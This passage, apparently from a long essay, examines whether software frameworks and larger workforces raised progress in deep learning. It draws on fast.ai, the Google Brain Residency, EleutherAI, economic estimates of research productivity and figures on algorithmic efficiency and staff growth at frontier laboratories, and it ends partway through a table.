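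But the students did not have to find the problem. Super-convergence came from a paper by Leslie Smith of the Naval Research Laboratory, which no academic venue had accepted and no major library had implemented. Howard, who had 25 years of experience in machine learning, took it up in his course. The work on ImageNet was divided in the same way. Researchers usually cropped photographs to a square before classifying them. Howard suspected that this was wasteful and mentioned it to Shaw, who worked out how to use the whole rectangle, cutting the time needed to reach 93% accuracy by 23%. The third member of the August team, Yaroslav Bulatov, worked for a technology unit of the US Department of Defense and had already run machine learning experiments on Google's internal systems.

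Howard took the results as evidence that good ideas matter more than big computers, and he listed several standard techniques that researchers had invented without large machines. His argument was plausible for image classification in 2018. However, the $40 is the price of one successful run and excludes the experiments that came before it. Amazon had also donated computing credits for the spring competition. A group without credits could have afforded the final run but might not have been able to afford the earlier experiments.

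### The Google Brain Residency

Google announced its residency in October 2015, a month before it released TensorFlow, and the first residents arrived in June 2016. They spent a year with Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team. According to *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017), some were new graduates, with degrees ranging from bachelor's to doctorate in subjects including computer science, physics, mathematics, biology and neuroscience, and others had worked in industry for years.

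The first class of the Google AI Residency had 27 people, according to Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018). The next class had 35, and by 2019 the programme had grown to nearly 100 residents in nine locations, according to Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*. That is still very few compared with the tens of thousands of newcomers on arXiv each year.

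Some residents were new to deep learning. Melody Guan, who had studied statistics, physics and chemistry, had never done deep learning or serious programming before. She had planned a doctorate in statistics but went to Stanford's computer science programme instead. Raffel writes in *my year at brain* that he arrived with a doctorate on machine learning for music, and he compares the residency to a year of a doctorate spent at a company. Since he was already trained, the class's output can't all be credited to newcomers.

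*The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017), written by two former residents, reports that residents had published more than 30 papers by the end of the first year, with 18 more under review. The total probably includes short workshop papers, because Raffel's two contributions to ICLR were of that kind. One of the best-known results was neural architecture search, by the resident Barret Zoph and the Google researcher Quoc Le. They trained one neural network to design others, and it produced a component for processing sequences that beat the widely used LSTM on several tasks. Another resident, Azalia Mirhoseini, co-wrote the paper on the sparsely gated mixture-of-experts layer, which reduces the computation very large networks need by using only parts of them for each input.

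Dean and Phillips's list of papers from the first seven months marks which authors were residents. Every paper has at least one author who was not a resident. Residents were first author on nine of the 14 papers submitted to ICLR, so they led a good deal of the research. It is impossible to tell from the list how much the established researchers would have achieved without them.

Several of the papers used mean field theory, a technique from physics, to predict which networks would train successfully, rather than trying them all. This may be a small example of outsiders bringing in a method from their own subject. Meckley also mentions a workshop that residents organised for theoretical physicists and deep learning researchers.

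By Raffel's account, the laboratory let him start experiments on dozens or even hundreds of graphics chips, whereas during his doctorate he had spent a lot of time tuning Theano code to get the most out of one. If he read a recent paper, there was a good chance that one of its authors sat nearby. His first project, a network that learned to skip parts of a sequence, worked only on a toy problem. He turned the idea into a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a network chooses which parts of its input to use, and published it at ICML, another leading conference. He also found that other residents were working on nearly the same model. They compared notes, and the other residents trained theirs differently, which reduced the duplication but did not eliminate it.

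Frameworks led at least some residents to apply to Google. One software engineer in the first class applied after experimenting with TensorFlow. After a year there, he still found models very difficult to build, train and debug, and thought this showed how much experience the work required.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform popular with video game players, and anyone could join. According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) in *EleutherAI*, there was no formal membership, and people belonged if they said they did. The early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. They wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had announced but not released for others to study.

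EleutherAI's volunteers got further than one would expect of volunteers, though they did not build a model as large as GPT-3. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, and wrote a toolkit for testing such models that other groups adopted. In 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion weights and was then the largest English language model available to the public. This work made it easier for other people to do research. Looking back in early 2023, EleutherAI counted 28 papers by its members in 18 months, though it had played only a minor part in some of them.

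Phang and colleagues report, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that a few people with hardly any background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks. The public server may have helped, since newcomers could read old discussions, including those about failed experiments that papers leave out, and see how a project went from an idea to a result. These cases count against the view that every beginner needs an experienced mentor assigned to them.

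The arrangement was fragile, though, because volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or didn't deliver it. Most couldn't keep up research alongside a full-time job, and many core members left for jobs or started their own organisations. In 2023 the group set up a non-profit institute, where more than twenty regular contributors could work full time. Raffel, the former Brain resident, joined its board. Before the institute existed, the group had also relied on companies such as the cloud provider CoreWeave to donate the computing power needed to train large models.

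By 2025 EleutherAI's server was attracting many people who wanted to contribute but had never done research, and nobody had a system for getting them started. EleutherAI responded with a mentored summer programme on 12 projects. It reported in May 2026 that the organisers had expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people, 99 of whom were still active at the end. At least four workshop papers followed, and most of the participants involved had not published before.

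Those four papers have 27 authors in total, or about 0.15 of a paper per author. The newcomers in Li and colleagues' data averaged about twice as much in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the summer programme lasted only weeks and some participants' work was still under review, but it suggests how little a first research project adds to the literature. Most of the value must lie in what the participants do next. Several said the programme had helped them find a job or a place on a longer fellowship.

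### What software did not supply

EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* requires no research experience for its 2026 programme, but most projects expect applicants to know Python, and many also ask for PyTorch. The frameworks that made the field easier to enter are now often a prerequisite for beginners. The programme provides an experienced researcher who has already chosen a question, broken it into steps and listed what to read first.

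Choosing the question seems to be the harder thing to learn. The fast.ai students and the EleutherAI volunteers got around this partly by adopting targets that others had set. DAWNBench gave the students a target accuracy and a way to measure success, and GPT-3 had already shown the volunteers that a very large language model was worth building. A newcomer can therefore contribute quickly when the goal is fixed and the open question is how to reach it. Noticing that a rejected paper from a naval laboratory deserves another look takes more judgement, which came from Howard rather than from PyTorch.

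Frameworks may still have helped newcomers develop judgement faster. A student who can test an idea in an afternoon finds out sooner that it was a bad one, and will have tried many more ideas by the end of a doctorate than a student who had to write her own gradient code. The three routes can't be used to test this, because everyone in them used modern software. The residents also had mentors and enormous computing power, so we can't tell from their success whether software, mentors or computing power helped most.

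Experienced people's time is in shorter supply than free software. MATS, a programme that trains researchers in AI safety, had 57 mentors for 98 fellows in the summer of 2025. Leading laboratories also continue to run such programmes, and OpenAI (2025) describes its residency as a way for physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists to move into AI. If a better framework triples the number of people who want to do research while the number of willing mentors stays the same, most of the additional people will either wait or start without help. Some will manage, since half of the newcomer-only authors in Li and colleagues' data published again. But more people will be able to use the software than can usefully join the research, at least until some newcomers are experienced enough to teach.

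## Benchmark records set against the number of researchers

If better tools mainly made deep learning researchers faster, progress per researcher should have risen as the tools improved. Economists who measured progress per researcher in older industries usually found that it fell, and a few people have since applied the same method to machine learning. The method is easiest to follow for computer chips.

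### Chips

Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density growing at 35% a year took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The number of effective researchers is the number of people that research spending could have hired. Bloom and colleagues calculate it for semiconductors by adding up what several dozen firms spent on research and dividing by the average earnings of men with a college degree. Matt Clancy (2023), reviewing the debate for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years, even if half the money goes to equipment. The method also gives less able people less weight if they earn less.

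### Returns to research

The production function for ideas turns these growth rates into a figure for the returns to research:

Ȧ/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is chip density and L is research effort. If density grows at a steady rate, the left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too. L^λ then has to grow exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

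and therefore

λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of L

For chips, this ratio is 35% divided by 6.8%, or about 5, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. The totals are consistent with this. Effort rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings, while density doubled about 22 times.

The result depends on whose spending counts as chip research. In their narrow version, Bloom and colleagues scale each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, which for Intel fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. The last column below divides 35% by the growth of effort.

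| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort a year | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel's research effort grew so much because the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Growth measured from a tiny base looks exaggerated in the same way, and deep learning started from a few hundred people.

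Returns to research can be high even though research productivity fell 18-fold, because transistor density doubled so many times. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen so quickly in semiconductors because effort rose so sharply. With eighteen times as many people working on the problem, the easier ideas are used up sooner.

### Ninety-three benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu applied this approach to machine learning in his master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). He measured progress by the records on 93 benchmarks. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article by Clancy in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, the benchmarks covered computer vision (56 of them), language, and machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different people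 who had published on each subject in Web of Science, an index of research publications, or on arXiv.

In computer vision, effort rose about tenfold while the records improved no faster than before, so the improvement per researcher fell. The same happened in work on language and graphs. Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by between 4% and 26% a year, depending on the area and the estimate. At 4% a year, productivity halves in 17 years, a slower decline than in chips. At 26%, it halves in two to three years, and the field needs about a third more researchers every year to keep its pace.

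Besiroglu found that duplication lowers what each extra researcher contributes, but that earlier discoveries help researchers make later ones. Benchmarks probably make duplication worse than elsewhere, because only the best result counts. If each team has a one in ten chance of beating a record in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten teams and 88% with 20. Doubling the number of teams therefore raises the chance of a new record by only about a third, even if no two teams try the same thing. Teams that try the same thing, like the Google residents who found that they were building nearly the same model, add even less.

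Earlier discoveries can help researchers, but not enough to sustain the same percentage growth with the same number of people. This corresponds to a β below 1. If β is a half, for example, a field whose stock of ideas has quadrupled adds twice as much each year as it used to with the same number of people. Because the stock is four times as large, the percentage growth is half what it was. Research productivity therefore halves, even though each researcher discovers more than a predecessor did.

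Besiroglu may have underestimated or overestimated the fall in research productivity. If records rose partly because somebody bought more chips, the ideas contributed per researcher fell faster than he estimated. But his count of authors includes people who were not trying to set records, such as cardiologists who apply a standard network to heart scans. If their share grew, the effort put into records grew more slowly than the number of authors, and productivity fell by less than he estimated.

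### Chess engines

Besiroglu and two colleagues at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, later worked on better ways to estimate λ and β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that dividing growth rates can give badly wrong answers, because the derivation assumes that progress and effort have both been growing steadily for a long time.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort can overstate the returns to research. For example, a field might start with an efficiency of 1 and each year add as much efficiency as it has effort. Effort also starts at 1 and grows by 5% a year. Here λ and β both equal 1, so the true returns to research are 1. After ten years, effort has risen by 63% and efficiency has risen to 13.6. Dividing their average growth rates gives returns of more than 5. The ratio is too high because the early gains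 were large compared with the field's initial stock of ideas, and they would have come even if effort hadn't grown.

The best data Erdil and colleagues have are for Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers and other contributors have improved since 2013. They converted its playing strength into efficiency, counting a gain of about 100 rating points as a doubling. They measured effort by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, the platform where contributors try out changes to the program. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4. A statistical model fitted to 255 observations gives returns of 0.825, about a third of that, with a standard error of 0.15. The model's estimate of λ is 0.39, which means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only 31%.

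Effort is measured here by the number of tests run, so a tool that let each contributor run twice as many tests would double measured effort without raising measured productivity.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each, the average rate of progress. They started with a deliberately vague assumption about the parameters that allowed returns anywhere from about 0.03 to 37, then calculated how much each figure narrowed that range. Reinforcement learning, in the table below, trains a program by trial and reward. SAT solvers decide whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits.

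| Software | Growth rates divided | Estimated returns | Range (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | not given |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The ranges for vision and reinforcement learning both include 1, so these data can't settle whether doubling the effort raises efficiency by more or less than a factor of two. The ranges are also too narrow, because they assume that the authors were counted correctly. Efficiency in vision doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and a ratio of 1.45 implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. That count covers people publishing on computer vision and deep learning together, a combination that hardly existed in 2012. Li and colleagues' count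 of AI authors on arXiv doubled only about every 28 months, which would put the returns in vision at 28 divided by 9, or about 3. Their count is wrong for vision because it covers all of AI, but nobody can say exactly what the right one would be.

Erdil and colleagues also re-examined the figures for the whole American economy that Bloom and colleagues had used. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity growth. They don't claim that λ is zero, but the belief that research effort did affect growth needs support from outside these data.

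Another weakness of the chess estimate, which applies even more to deep learning, is that people may put more effort into a subject because it is going well. Many researchers moved into deep learning after 2012 because it had started to outperform other methods, so a formula that treats their arrival as the cause of progress partly reverses cause and effect. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that changed the amount of effort but could not have affected progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor and didn't find one. The release of a framework wouldn't work either, because it brings in researchers and also makes them faster.

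### People and computation

Besiroglu's approach attributes all progress to people. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, divide the credit between people and computing power using a standard formula:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A is a multiplier for everything else, not the stock of ideas. The exponent α is the weight on computing power. In economic theory, a business that spends its money sensibly pays a share α of its output to the owners of its equipment and the rest to its staff. American research organisations pay about 80% to staff, so Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.2 and the weight on labour at 0.8.

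With these weights, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies output by 1.74. The imaginary field that went from 100 researchers to 200 would complete about 350 projects a year, compared with 400 if chips didn't matter and 200 if every project needed five chips. Doubling the chips without adding researchers would multiply output by only 1.15.

Labour has most of the weight, but computing power has grown so much faster that it still accounts for much of the progress. With a weight of 0.2, computing power would double output every ten years by itself if it doubled every two years. AI papers and patents have grown at roughly that rate over the long run, and Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that Moore's Law is the dominant factor.

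The 0.8 weight on labour should be treated with caution, because it comes from the accounts of research organisations in general, not from measurements of AI research. The same method would give a much lower weight for a laboratory that spent more on chips than on salaries. Douglas and Verstyuk also assume that AI has always used the same fraction of the country's computing power, but they give a reason to doubt this, which is that NVIDIA's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The formula fits papers and patents well, but a good fit is easy to get when everything in the formula grows steadily. It fits benchmarks less well, which doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk say that faster growth in AI's computing power would close some of that gap.

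### Average ability

Researchers' measured productivity can fall even if ideas are no harder to find. Suppose 100 researchers each find ten ideas a year. The field doubles, and because the most able people were already in it, the new 100 find six each. The average drops from ten to eight, a fall of 20%, although the original 100 still find ten each.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a substantial part of the long decline in American research productivity came from a fall in researchers' average ability as research took a larger share of the workforce. They model workers who choose between research and other jobs, and estimate from earnings data that average ability fell substantially. In their slides, they call this part of the decline transitory. Research can't take a growing share of the workforce forever, and when the share levels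 off, average ability should stop falling.

Nobody seems to have done the same for machine learning, and the model wouldn't transfer easily. In the version that Ekerdt and Wu describe in 2026, whoever discovers an idea gets a perpetual patent on it, whereas most deep learning researchers publish their ideas and earn salaries and reputation. But the mechanism should matter more for Besiroglu's figures than for chips, because Bloom and colleagues count a low-paid researcher as less than a full one, while Besiroglu counts everybody who published as one. Recent arrivals on arXiv produced about a third as much as continuing authors, often because they were inexperienced rather than less able. Until such people improve, a tool that makes a field easier to enter will lower average productivity by bringing them in.

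New researchers may also have more to learn than earlier ones did. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-established AI journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent arXiv papers. Teams and reference lists grew between 1983 and 2023, which the post takes as evidence that researchers need to know more before they can contribute. A commenter objected that changing customs about collaboration and citation would explain the trend at least as well, and the author conceded that he had put his case too strongly. The objection seems right, since teams have grown in nearly every subject. The frameworks also reduced what newcomers had to learn, since a student in 2020 no longer had to learn CUDA.

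### Percentages per head

Some critics accept the data but reject the measure. Clancy notes that between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Because yields went from about 100 bushels to 150, the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1%, which by Bloom and colleagues' definition means research productivity dropped by a third. But one could argue that research got no harder, since about the same amount of it added about the same amount of corn per acre each year. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, similarly asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

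What's New Under the Sun argues that the growth models Bloom and colleagues tested already assume better tools. In those models, researchers' equipment and knowledge improve along with the rest of the economy, which lets a constant number of researchers sustain constant percentage growth. The data show that better tools were not enough to sustain that growth without more researchers.

Benchmarks add a difficulty, because the percentage improvement depends on how the score is expressed. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise the record accuracy on a test from 90% to 95% in one year, and from 95% to 97.5% in the next. Accuracy grew by 5.6% and then by 2.6%, so research productivity more than halved. But the error rate fell by half both times, so by that measure productivity didn't change. Erdil and colleagues advise choosing the measure that would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did.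 That is reasonable, but ten years of data from a new field will often fit more than one measure.

Researchers may also be working on something other than the outcome being measured. Crop scientists, for example, breed plants for pest resistance as well as yield. What's New Under the Sun argues that this can't explain the whole decline in research productivity for corn, because the share of research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. This argument is weaker for computer vision. Research effort there rose tenfold, so the share of authors trying to beat the records would have had to fall by 90% to leave productivity unchanged. The share probably didn't fall that far, but it could easily have fallen by half as the field filled with people applying known methods to their own data.

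Alexey Guzey and Eirik Rischel have argued that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, not from improving old ones, as when people built cars instead of breeding faster horses. Deep learning programs now do many things that had no benchmark in 2010. Douglas and Verstyuk try to account for this with an index that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets and rises both when a new pair appears and when a record improves. But how much a new task should count compared with a better score on an old one is a matter of judgement.

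*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas by patents and finds that American firms' patents per unit of research spending have risen. It also finds that firms now grow less for a given growth in their patents. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, based on an earlier version of the study, concludes that Bloom and colleagues confused finding ideas with selling them, because a better seed doesn't raise yields if farmers don't buy it. This criticism hardly applies to benchmarks, because a network can set a record without anyone buying it. Patent counts also share some of the defects of paper counts, and changes in patent law can alter them without any change in research.

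### Better tools and falling productivity

Nearly all of this evidence suggests that progress per researcher in machine learning fell while the tools improved, though by how much is very uncertain. Progress per researcher could have fallen even if the tools worked very well.

In an example of the speed channel, a field has 100 units of efficiency and its researchers add ten units a year. This is the corn case, with β equal to 1. A new framework makes the same researchers permanently twice as fast, so they add 20 units a year.

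| | Efficiency without the tool | Growth that year | Efficiency with the tool | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10% | 100 | 20% |
| Eleventh year | 200 | 5% | 300 | 6.7% |
| Twenty-first year | 300 | 3.3% | 500 | 4% |

Research productivity jumps when the tool arrives, then falls every year until it is almost back to where it would have been without the tool. The researchers are still working twice as fast, though, and the field is far ahead. The proper comparison is between the level the field reaches with the tool, 500, and the level it would have reached without it, 300, but the second number can't be observed in a real field. Someone who compared the first year with the twenty-first would see productivity drop from 20% to 4% and might well blame the tool.

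The entry channel looks even worse by this measure. If a tool doubles the number of researchers and λ is 3/4, progress per head drops by 16% at once. It keeps dropping as the larger workforce uses up ideas more quickly, and the newcomers' inexperience lowers it further. A framework that brought tens of thousands of people into deep learning should therefore have reduced research productivity, and the more people it attracted, the larger the reduction. The falls of 4% to 26% a year that Besiroglu reports are what one would expect if most of the growth came through entry, but also if ideas had become harder to find and tools had not helped.

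Timing might help to tell these explanations apart. Vision researchers had Caffe about a year before language researchers had a comparable tool in Keras. If frameworks made researchers faster, progress per author on the language benchmarks should have jumped relative to vision shortly after Keras appeared in 2015, before settling back. Besiroglu's benchmarks cover both subjects, so someone could check this. The period to compare is short, because language researchers began switching to a new kind of network, the transformer, after 2017, and the effect of that switch would swamp the effect of any software library.

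## Staff growth and algorithmic efficiency at the leading laboratories

A handful of companies train the most capable language models, so one can compare their progress with the size of their own staff instead of with the number of people who have published on the subject. Good frameworks had been free for years when these companies began hiring at their fastest, around 2022, so the frameworks can't explain the hiring. The comparison does show what happened to progress while the laboratories added people very quickly.

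The measure is again the returns to research, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Percentages are misleading when quantities double or triple within a year, so growth rates in this section are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every year grows at a rate of 0.69, one that triples at 1.10, and one that rises tenfold at 2.30.

### How fast training became cheaper

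The best-known estimate, made in 2024 by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that their data covers 2012 to 2023 and concentrates on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. The data leaves out post-training, the later stage that turns the model into a useful assistant. Post-training has become much more important since 2023, so the estimate is a better guide to the earlier period than to current progress.

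Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached an estimate of 3.5 for the yearly gain from better methods by a different route. They used the time horizon, a measure by the testing organisation METR of the longest software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold a year. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, large and small versions share the same training methods, and ten times the computation lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 2.8. At that rate, computation alone would have had to grow nearly 14-fold a year to produce the trend. It grew about fourfold, which leaves a factor of roughly 3.5 for better methods. The weak point is the 2.8, which comes from only two families and mostly from horizons that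 they inferred from benchmark scores.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues investigated the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They ran small experiments that removed one innovation at a time. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that the others in the literature contributed less than another tenfold. Together these give a gain of under 100-fold at small scale, or about 1.5 times a year over eleven years, compared with about 2.5 times a year for the 22,000-fold estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report the same two rates from the study, the lower for small models and the higher for frontier models.

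Much of the gap seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. In the experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an old LSTM when the training run used 10^15 operations, and 26 times less when the run was thirty times bigger. Extrapolating this trend to the size of frontier models gives a gain of over 20,000 times, but that size is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a good part of the measured progress came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Measured efficiency could then have kept rising for years as budgets grew, even if researchers had found little that was new.

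Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now thinks the true rate is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he estimated it at about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with a range of 2 to 50, and said his answer might vary from day to day. One reason for the higher figure is that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, matched older models on science and mathematics questions with about a tenth of the training computation. He also doubts the tenfold figure, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, is about a million times more efficient, and their designs don't look that different. He suspects that much of the difference comes from better training data.

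The highest estimates of efficiency growth come from tracking models that catch up with earlier ones using less computation. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, fitted a trend to the models that had used the least computation so far to reach each level of capability, and estimated gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Such models can learn from the output of a bigger one, a technique called distillation, and estimates usually leave out the computation used for the bigger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. Trends based on a few models are also very sensitive to release dates. Ho mentions that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and a fifth of the training computation, a pace that would raise efficiency 240 million-fold if it held for a year.

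| Estimate | Fall in computation a year | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold (2 to 37) | Software tasks, some post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5-fold (small models), 2.5-fold (frontier) | Pre-training, partly by experiment |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold (2 to 50) | All training, a personal best guess |
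| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

The estimates are lower when they exclude better data and post-training. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, held the data and model size fixed and found an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. The apparent agreement around three is also partly accidental. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures between three and four times a year, but one comes from training computation, one from the prices of open models, and one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Ho also reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that could invalidate the 2024 estimate. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and without that assumption the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

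### Counting the staff

Cunningham and colleagues cite two sources on workforce growth. Epoch AI's company data show total staff at the frontier laboratories growing by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find a similar range for Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. Over three years, a laboratory of 500 people would grow to 4,000 at the lower rate and 13,500 at the higher one.

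Other calculations of staff growth at OpenAI alone are lower. One, also based on Epoch's data, gives 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold. The two papers share an author, so the difference probably reflects the years covered rather than a disagreement.

All these figures include every employee. PitchBook, the business database Whitfill and Wu used, doesn't separate researchers and engineers from operations or product staff. Whitfill and Wu note that this doesn't matter if the mix of staff stays constant, but the mix probably changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and a company with a popular product needs salespeople, lawyers and customer support. Suppose a laboratory grows in two years from 400 staff, including 300 researchers, to 2,000 staff, including 800 researchers. Its total staff grows 2.2-fold a year, but its number of researchers grows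 only 1.6-fold. If efficiency triples each year, the returns to research are 1.4 based on total staff and 2.2 based on researchers alone.

Headcount also leaves out people who contribute from outside the laboratories. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. If better data is behind much of the progress, as Ho suspects, the people who wrote and checked that data did part of the research but aren't counted as laboratory staff. The net effect is hard to guess, because counting support staff and leaving out contractors can distort the growth rate in opposite directions.

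The growth of a laboratory also does not measure entry into the field. A deep learning professor who leaves her university for Anthropic adds to the laboratory's staff but not to the number of people in the field. She may get much more done there, with more chips and better engineers around her, but that is closer to making researchers faster than to adding more of them, although no tool was responsible for it.

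### Weighting effort by spending

A laboratory's research effort also includes computation, which an economist would add to the staff by looking at what each costs. Cunningham and colleagues use this formula:

growth of effort = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is inference compute, meaning the chips that run AI models to help with research. Each g is the growth rate of an input, and each S is its share of research spending. As in Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, spending shares can serve as weights if the last dollar buys the same amount of progress wherever the laboratory spends it. If two thirds of the budget goes to computation, 1% more computation adds about two thirds of a percent to total effort. If the laboratory misjudges where its money is most useful, the shares reflect only what its managers believed.

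*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill (2025), gives the clearest worked example, which covers OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They combine training and experimental compute and exclude inference.

| Input | Growth rate | Multiple a year | Weight | Contribution to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.30 | 3.7 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
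| Total effort | 1.15 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Ho and Whitfill put the growth of efficiency at 1.10 in log terms, or about threefold a year. They divide this by 1.15, the weighted growth of research inputs, to get returns of about 0.95. The weights come from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute's share 59%. That share rises to about 75% if one counts only research staff, adds their equity and includes more kinds of research spending. Ho and Whitfill used the middle of this range, but the choice matters little because the returns stay between 0.93 and 0.99 throughout.

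By this estimate, about a quarter of the growth in OpenAI's research effort came from adding people and three quarters from adding computation. This may be the closest thing to a measure of hiring's contribution at a leading laboratory, but it relies on total headcount, which may have grown faster than the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grew only 1.6-fold a year, their share would be about 15%.

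The method also can barely detect whether better tools made researchers faster, even if the gain was substantial. If better software had made every OpenAI researcher 20% more productive each year from 2022 on, counting this as extra staff would lower the returns from 0.95 to 0.91, a change far smaller than the uncertainty in the other numbers.

Cunningham and colleagues simplify the calculation in their own paper by assuming that staff and experimental compute both triple every year. They base the compute assumption on the world's stock of AI chips, which has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The weighted average of the two then also triples, whatever the weights. With efficiency tripling too, the returns are 1.10 divided by 1.10, or exactly 1. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the returns are 2.30 divided by 1.10, or 2.1.

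They leave out inference because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much it costs them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If inference made up 5% of spending on average and grew 100-fold over a year, while everything else tripled, effort would grow about 3.6-fold and the returns would drop from 1 to 0.86. But leaving it out probably did little harm for the years up to 2024.

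A more serious weakness is that the two growth rates in the ratio come from different periods. The threefold rise in efficiency describes 2012 to 2023, while most of the figures for staff and chips start in 2022 or later. Returns were above 1 in the earlier period if effort grew more slowly then, and they are above 1 now if efficiency has grown faster since. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish the computation used to train models after 2024, so that others can measure both rates over the same years.

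### Whose workforce counts

Another measure of the people behind this progress is Li and colleagues' count of computer scientists who posted on arXiv. It nearly doubled from 2021 to 2025, growing only 19% a year, a log growth rate of 0.17. Dividing the log growth rate for the same threefold rise in efficiency by this rate gives returns of 6.4. The table shows how much the estimated returns depend on the choice of workforce and efficiency estimate.

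| Measure of effort | Growth a year | Efficiency ×1.5 | Efficiency ×3 | Efficiency ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
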